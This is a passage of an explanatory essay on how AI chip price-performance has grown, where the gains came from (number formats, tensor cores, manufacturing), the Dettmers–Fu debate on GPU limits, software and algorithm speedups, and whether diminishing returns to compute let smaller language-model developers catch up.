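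Circuits for long numbers take up silicon that could be used for short ones, and NVIDIA favored short numbers because AI companies buy most of the chips. AMD chose differently, and its best GPU of 2025 is about 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64-bit arithmetic. A laboratory can still buy a faster chip for simulations, but it may have to move programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, to AMD's less developed software. Otherwise it can keep its old GPUs or rewrite its programs so that most of the work uses shorter numbers.

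### What buyers got for their money

The trends above count every GPU model equally, regardless of how many were sold. Epoch AI instead adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divides it by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The series covers 24 chips, including Google's and Amazon's. Performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent.

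Almost all of this growth came in the second half. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by just 6 percent a year. Most spending in that period went to the H100 and the closely related H200, and the H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. NVIDIA then began shipping Blackwell chips, and the first to sell widely, the GB200, offered nearly 1.8 times the H100's performance per dollar. By the end of 2025, Blackwell accounted for 79 percent of spending.

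The series includes only one change of chip generation, so it is a weak basis for an annual rate. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold rise in performance per dollar over two and three-quarter years, or 40 percent a year. The confidence interval comes from resampling the same twelve quarters, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the next generation brings a smaller or later jump.

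Epoch AI corrects for number format by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the bits in each number. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits. All three give a score of 4,992 trillion, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's score.

This works as long as halving the bits doubles the speed, but on the B300, going from 8 bits to 4 more than triples it. Del Sozzo and colleagues list 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, so the chip scores 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4. Epoch AI puts the GB300, which uses the same GPU, at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, and only the 4-bit score comes near that. Scored at 8 bits, the GB300 would be a worse buy than the GB200 before it, and the 2.5-fold gain would shrink to about twofold, or 30 percent a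 year. Whether the higher score is fair depends on how much of a buyer's work can run at 4 bits.

The two studies find similar rates despite their different methods. Epoch AI's rate is 45 percent without the inflation adjustment, and the other study's 40.8 percent lies inside its interval. But one study covers three years of an AI boom, and the other covers eighteen years of mostly smaller sales. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside customer would pay.

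Two earlier Epoch AI studies had found performance per dollar growing more slowly, by about 30 percent a year. They covered 170 devices of many types and measured tensor cores, the circuits NVIDIA added for AI, separately from ordinary ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to the tensor-core figure as soon as a chip has them. This is reasonable for estimating what AI companies gained, but it adds a one-time jump to the trend.

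### Where the gains came from

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has broken down how the company's chips have improved at running AI models. In his slides for *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Hot Chips, 2023), he compares the K20X of 2012, at about 4 trillion operations a second, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. A later version, shown at the National Academies, adds the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

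| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 times | 32 times |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 12.5 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 times | 2 times |
| Larger die area | | 2 times |
| Total | 1,000 times | about 5,000 times |

Manufacturing contributed very little of this, although the chips went from 28 nm to 5 nm and then to a refined version of it. Because the factors multiply, their shares are best measured in logarithms. Manufacturing's share is about 13 percent, compared with 40 percent for shorter numbers. Dally has reason to stress the work of NVIDIA's own designers, and the split is somewhat artificial, since denser nodes also made room for the new circuits. The split also applies only to AI. Epoch AI's older study *Predicting GPU Performance* found that transistor size and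 the number of cores explained almost all progress among 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. It forecast 32-bit performance, which excludes any gain from shorter numbers.

Shorter numbers help because the size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers is roughly proportional to the square of their length. NVIDIA went from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit in 2016, and later to 8-bit and 4-bit. The length can be halved at most twice more, to 2 bits and then 1. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four, so it is doubtful that models would still work well at those lengths.

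"Complex instructions" mainly means tensor cores, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017. An ordinary core fetches and decodes an instruction for every multiplication and addition, while a tensor core uses one instruction for a whole block of numbers. According to slides from a talk at MLSys, a machine learning conference, the overhead for a single 16-bit multiply-and-add used 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. For a tensor-core instruction, it used only 16 to 22 percent as much. Removing the rest of the overhead would save less than a fifth of the energy, so designers cannot repeat this gain.

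The doubling from sparsity applies only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. The doubling from die area comes from joining two large pieces of silicon into one GPU, because a single piece was already as large as chip-printing machines can expose. With cost per transistor flat, the larger GPU is faster but doesn't necessarily give buyers more computing per dollar.

Dally's list covers only arithmetic, so it leaves out high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. NVIDIA adopted these stacks in 2016 and more than doubled its best bandwidth in one step, from 333 to 732 billion bytes a second. The stacks are expensive, however. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew by 4.6 percent a year on GPUs with ordinary graphics memory, and by 7.8 percent a year when they included GPUs with high-bandwidth memory.

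### Huang's law

People often sum up NVIDIA's progress as "Huang's law", after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes the 2020 version by the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Christopher Mims, that the performance of AI chips more than doubles every two years. Data from Del Sozzo and colleagues support this, with a doubling time of 1.43 years for 16-bit performance and close to two years for 16-bit performance per dollar.

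NVIDIA claimed a much larger gain in 2024, a thousandfold in eight years, or 138 percent a year. It compared the P100's 19 trillion operations a second at 16 bits with Blackwell's 20,000 trillion at 4 bits with sparsity. Without sparsity, Blackwell's figure is 10,000 trillion, and at 16 bits it would be about 2,500 trillion. That makes the gain 130-fold, or 84 percent a year, which is still very fast. The other factor of eight came from using 4-bit numbers and sparsity. It was a real benefit for models that run well on 4-bit numbers, but anyone who extends the 138 percent rate into the future is assuming that numbers can keep getting shorter.

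### Dettmers and Fu

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks this kind of progress is already over. He writes in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, posted in December 2025, that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and that everything since has been a one-off feature. He lists 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that speeds up data transfers within the chip, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. His research was on how few bits a language model needs, and he believes any further change in number format will trade speed against memory use. He expects better ways of connecting chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

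The list rests on an argument about the distance data has to travel. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but the cost of moving data across the chip and from memory falls much more slowly. Dettmers says designers could easily build a chip with far more arithmetic capacity, but they could not supply it with data fast enough. The slow growth of bandwidth per dollar is good evidence for this part of his case.

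But the date is wrong. Dettmers offers no price data to support it, and three of his six features came before 2018. NVIDIA introduced 16-bit hardware and high-bandwidth memory in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017. Performance per dollar also kept rising. Epoch AI's figures, which correct for format, imply that the A100 of 2020 offered about ten times the performance per dollar of the P100 of 2016, and that the GB200 of late 2024 offered about 2.7 times that of the A100. Growth fell from nearly 80 percent a year to about 25 percent. Dettmers therefore seems to be right that the largest gains came in a burst, but at 25 percent a year, performance per dollar still doubles about every three years.

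The idea of one-off features is also hard to disprove, since any improvement looks like one afterwards. It is more useful to ask whether engineers will keep finding new ones. John Hennessy, the computer architect and former president of Stanford, is fairly pessimistic. In slides for a 2026 talk at Stanford, he writes that the first decade of specialized chips is nearly over and its "easy gains largely harvested".

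Rubin is the first test of Dettmers's claim since he wrote, and in engineering terms it is a meaningful improvement. In 4-bit arithmetic it is more than three times as fast as the B300, partly because NVIDIA moved the circuits that communicate with other chips onto separate pieces of silicon, which freed perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the main pieces for arithmetic. Its bandwidth is about 2.5 times that of the B200.

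Price-performance is much less certain. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) estimated in March that Rubin might cost nearly five times as much per watt as Blackwell, because NVIDIA tends to charge based on what a chip is worth to customers. If that is right and Rubin draws at least as much power as the B300, a dollar would buy less 4-bit arithmetic than before. Lockwood's figure is a guess based on how much revenue the chips might earn, and the true increase could be far smaller. He also notes that memory has become more expensive, which makes a quick recovery in bandwidth per dollar unlikely.

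Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, answered Dettmers a week after the post. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of a chip's peak arithmetic, and that chips answering users' requests often use less than 10 percent. He adds that today's models were trained on older hardware, so they don't yet show the effect of the newest chips. Fu again relied mainly on the unused capacity when he debated Dettmers on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

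Fu's 20 percent holds for at least one large model. Nesov, a commentator on AI forums, quotes Meta's statement that its Llama 4 Behemoth training run achieved 390 trillion operations a second per GPU with 8-bit numbers. That is about 20 percent of the H100's 8-bit peak, which is about 2,000 trillion without sparsity. The 16-bit peak is half as high, so the same speed would be 39 percent of it. Much of the unused capacity therefore comes from the doubling of the peak at 8 bits, which Meta's engineers could not turn into actual speed.

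The same caution applies to the chips that run models for users. When these chips are waiting for data from memory, their arithmetic units are underused, as Dettmers's argument predicts, and better software can fix only part of the problem. Raising use from 20 percent to 100 percent would be a one-time fivefold gain, which no one could achieve in practice. But even a doubling would equal about three years of hardware progress at 25 percent a year, and it would apply to chips that companies have already bought.

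## Software, algorithms and the diminishing returns to compute

Fu's advice to get more out of chips that companies already own applies well beyond AI. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue that such work will have to replace much of what smaller transistors used to provide. Their "Top" is software, algorithms and hardware architecture, including specialized chips, and the "Bottom" is transistor physics and manufacturing.

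### Seven versions of one program

Leiserson and colleagues' main example is a program that multiplies two matrices, each a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, which takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions. A simple Python version took about seven hours on an 18-core computer. They then rewrote the program six times.

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Speedup over previous version | Speedup over Python |
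|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 4.4 | 47 |
| Parallel loops | 69.8 | 7.8 | 366 |
| Parallel divide and conquer | 3.80 | 18.4 | 6,727 |
| Plus vectorization | 1.10 | 3.5 | 23,224 |
| Plus AVX intrinsics | 0.41 | 2.7 | 62,806 |

Python is slow because its interpreter decodes each instruction every time the program reaches it, which happens billions of times in this case. Java translates the busiest parts into machine instructions while the program runs, and a C compiler translates the whole program before it runs. These three versions use only one core.

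Parallel loops spread the work over all 18 cores, but the program runs only 7.8 times faster because the cores spend much of their time waiting for data. Divide and conquer cuts the matrices into blocks small enough to fit in the cache, the fast memory beside each core. The processor can then use each number many times before fetching another. This step produces the largest single gain in the table by easing the same memory bottleneck that limits AI chips.

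With vectorization, the compiler uses instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once. In the last version, the programmers picked Intel's AVX vector instructions by hand. All seven versions do the same arithmetic, so none of the speedup comes from a better algorithm.

The figure of 60,000 is so high largely because the comparison starts from plain Python. Emery Berger writes in Computer Architecture Today that Python stores an integer in 24 bytes where 4 would do, and that libraries written in C can remove much of the language's slowness. *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), from the developers of the faster Python interpreter PyPy, reports a similar test and warns that a task so unsuited to Python would exaggerate the differences. In that test, the standard numerical library NumPy was by itself about 3,000 times faster than plain Python. Anyone who multiplies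 large matrices in Python probably uses NumPy already.

A programmer starting from C would still get a speedup of more than 1,300 times from the last four steps. But matrix multiplication is unusually easy to speed up because it is regular and splits neatly into parts. Leiserson told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that most applications won't see a speedup like this.

### Why the gains are uneven

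When transistors improved, programs ran faster without anyone rewriting them, so programmers could be wasteful. In *Software engineering can save us from the end of Moore's law*, a guest post for IEEE Spectrum, Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson describe the common shortcut of adapting a program that recognizes thousands of words when the software only needs to recognize "yes" and "no". If each such shortcut is 80 percent as efficient as a purpose-built solution, a program with twenty layers of them runs at about 1 percent of the possible speed (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012).

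Someone has to find and remove this waste program by program. A company may not know how much it will gain until it has paid for the work. Leiserson and colleagues therefore expect improvements at the Top to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". They also expect diminishing returns. The final matrix program already runs at about 40 percent of the processor's theoretical peak, so further tuning on that machine could make it at most 2.5 times faster.

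They think the best opportunities are in large components under one owner's control, such as a web browser, a database or the core software of a data center. Changing how a program stores its data can break every other program that relies on the old layout. An owner who controls all of those programs can change them together, and also keeps the savings. Larger companies also save more from the same improvement. Cutting computing costs by 1 percent saves $10 million a year for a company that spends $1 billion on computing, but only $1,000 for one that spends $100,000, which would not pay for a week of a good engineer's time. The companies in Thompson and Spanuth's fast lane are therefore also best placed to improve their software.

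### How fast algorithms improve

A better algorithm reaches the same answer in fewer steps. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 "algorithm families", each containing all the known exact methods for one problem. They measured how the number of steps in the worst case grows with the size of the problem, n. For example, a simple method for sorting a list takes about n² steps, while a good one takes about n log n.

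About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because a new algorithm avoided exponential growth in running time. For example, building an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly, once took exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to n³, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to n log n, which no one has improved on since. Researchers had made an average of 1.44 improvements to each family since its first algorithm.

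Better algorithms matter more for large problems. With a thousand items, the median algorithm family improved by 6 percent a year, and only 18 percent of families outpaced processors. With a billion items, the median was 28 percent a year, and 43 percent of families outpaced processors. Sherry and Thompson compared these rates with average processor progress from 1978 to 2017, which includes the best years of Dennard scaling. Algorithms would look better against today's CPUs, which improve by 10 to 15 percent a year. But progress in algorithms has also slowed. Researchers improved 34 percent of the families then known in the 1970s, and a smaller share in later decades.

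*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) cites a finding that around half of the problems in one collection already have exact algorithms with the best possible growth rate. Approximate algorithms can gain many orders of magnitude more, but only where a slightly wrong answer is acceptable. In *Paper notes*, Mytton questions how many published algorithms ever reach the programs that most programmers write.

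Matrix multiplication shows how far theory and practice can diverge. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices. In 1990 Coppersmith and Winograd published a method in which the number of steps grows only as about n^2.38.

For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, n³ is about 170 times as large as n^2.38. But the exponent leaves out a constant multiplier, which can be enormous even when the exponent is small. If the constant were a million times that of the schoolbook method, the 1990 method would be faster only for matrices with more than four billion rows, and storing one of those would take more than 100 million terabytes. Because the constants are so large, Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of this method or its successors. They consider matrix multiplication an exception, because constants hardly grew in the 65 percent of algorithm families where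 they could count the steps. Still, a lower exponent alone doesn't show that any real program will run faster.

### What more compute buys

Users can also get better results by running more calculations. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald, Lee and Manso found that deep learning had improved largely through more computing power, and warned that the cost of continuing would soon become unsustainable. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson, Ge and Manso studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that computing power explained 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in these areas, but that each equal improvement required multiplying the computing power again.

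AI companies kept paying. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, ask what happens if they continue. They start from a formula for language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in human text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The loss measures how badly the model predicts each token, on average, and C is the number of operations used in training. No model can remove the 1.7, because human text is never fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss, which falls by about 30 percent with ten times the compute (10^−0.155 ≈ 0.70). Halving it takes nearly 90 times the compute. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations lowers the total loss only from about 1.84 to 1.80.

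Gundlach and colleagues compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leading company that starts at the same sum and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Each year, hardware does 1.4 times as many operations per dollar for both, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows almost fourfold a year, and the leader's grows fourteenfold.

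The leader pulls ahead at first, and by the formula the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. Then both models' losses approach 1.7 and the gap shrinks, to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year twenty the leader would be spending more than $100 trillion on one model, roughly the yearly output of the world economy, so its spending would have to slow long before then. Slower spending would help the meek developer catch up sooner. The timing is less certain than the eventual narrowing. With an older estimate of the exponent, the gap peaks after about ten years.

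Although Thompson is a coauthor, the forecast is based on hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, which is the pace of Moore's law and close to what Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic per dollar. Algorithms contribute far more to the convergence than chips do, so if the hardware gain were only 1.1-fold and nothing else changed, the peak would come about half a year later.

### How a small fall in loss can hide a large gain

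The forecast matters only if models with similar losses have similar abilities, and there are several reasons to doubt that. One is that the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 10 to 90 percent. It has more or less learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only about 0.002.

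Long tasks also magnify small differences in accuracy. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a hundred-step task without error 37 percent of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent per step raises that success rate to 90 percent. Gundlach and colleagues include a version of this effect for tasks of up to five steps and find that the leader's advantage lasts longer as tasks gain steps. They also note that in competitive settings, such as a running race, a slight edge can decide who wins.

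They also argue for convergence based on how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. The smaller the gap in loss, the more text the observer needs. But their formula gives only about 13 tokens for a gap of 0.20 and about 265 for a gap of 0.01. Even after twenty years, such an observer would need only half a page, although a person would need much more.

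Gundlach and colleagues' most serious doubt is whether the formula applies beyond models that imitate a fixed body of human text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, so it can learn skills that the text doesn't contain. Synthetic data, which models generate, also changes what there is to learn. Since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, this uncertainty leaves a large gap in the argument.

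### Are models converging?

Gundlach and colleagues had little data to test their forecast in 2025, and the results were mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the best was quickly catching up with the best model at any price. Among models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap with the best model overall seemed constant or growing.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is a larger study, covering 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025. It uses a regression to divide each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts: training compute, progress shared by all developers, the developer's own techniques (the "secret sauce") and factors specific to the model.

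They found that compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The top score rose from 30 percent (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 85 percent (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. The extra compute alone would have accounted for more than this gain. Proprietary techniques did make a difference, with some developers using compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others, but they mattered mostly for smaller models.

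The same regressions show diminishing returns. Ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 75 percent among major developers' smaller models, but only to about 61 percent among their larger ones. Each figure is based on 61 models, and Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates of compute for the big proprietary ones.

Below the frontier, the compute needed to reach a given score fell quickly. Google's Flan-UL2 needed about 10^23.1 operations to score just over 15 percent, and NVIDIA's Minitron 4B later did so with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold. These figures probably overstate what a developer with little compute can do alone. NVIDIA made Minitron by trimming a much larger model it had already trained, and the 10^21.4 appears to count only the retraining afterwards. Small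 models made this way need less compute partly because someone else has already trained a larger one.

The price of using models at a given level of ability has also fallen quickly. Gundlach and colleagues assume a ninefold drop each year. They chose this figure to be cautious, because it was the slowest rate Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025).

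Chips account for only a small part of this. If hardware provides a factor of 1.4 each year, the remaining factor of about 6.4 has to come from smaller models, better training, more efficient software and lower profit margins. For AI, improvements in software and algorithms have recently contributed far more than improvements in chips.

Convergence therefore looks real for any fixed level of ability, which soon becomes cheap. But falling prices for old scores don't show that the leaders' advantage is shrinking, since prices would fall just as fast if the best models were pulling further ahead. A narrowing gap on a test like MMLU-Pro doesn't show it either, because the gap has to close as scores approach 100 percent. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which developers train largely by reinforcement learning. Gundlach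 and colleagues trusted their forecast least for these models.
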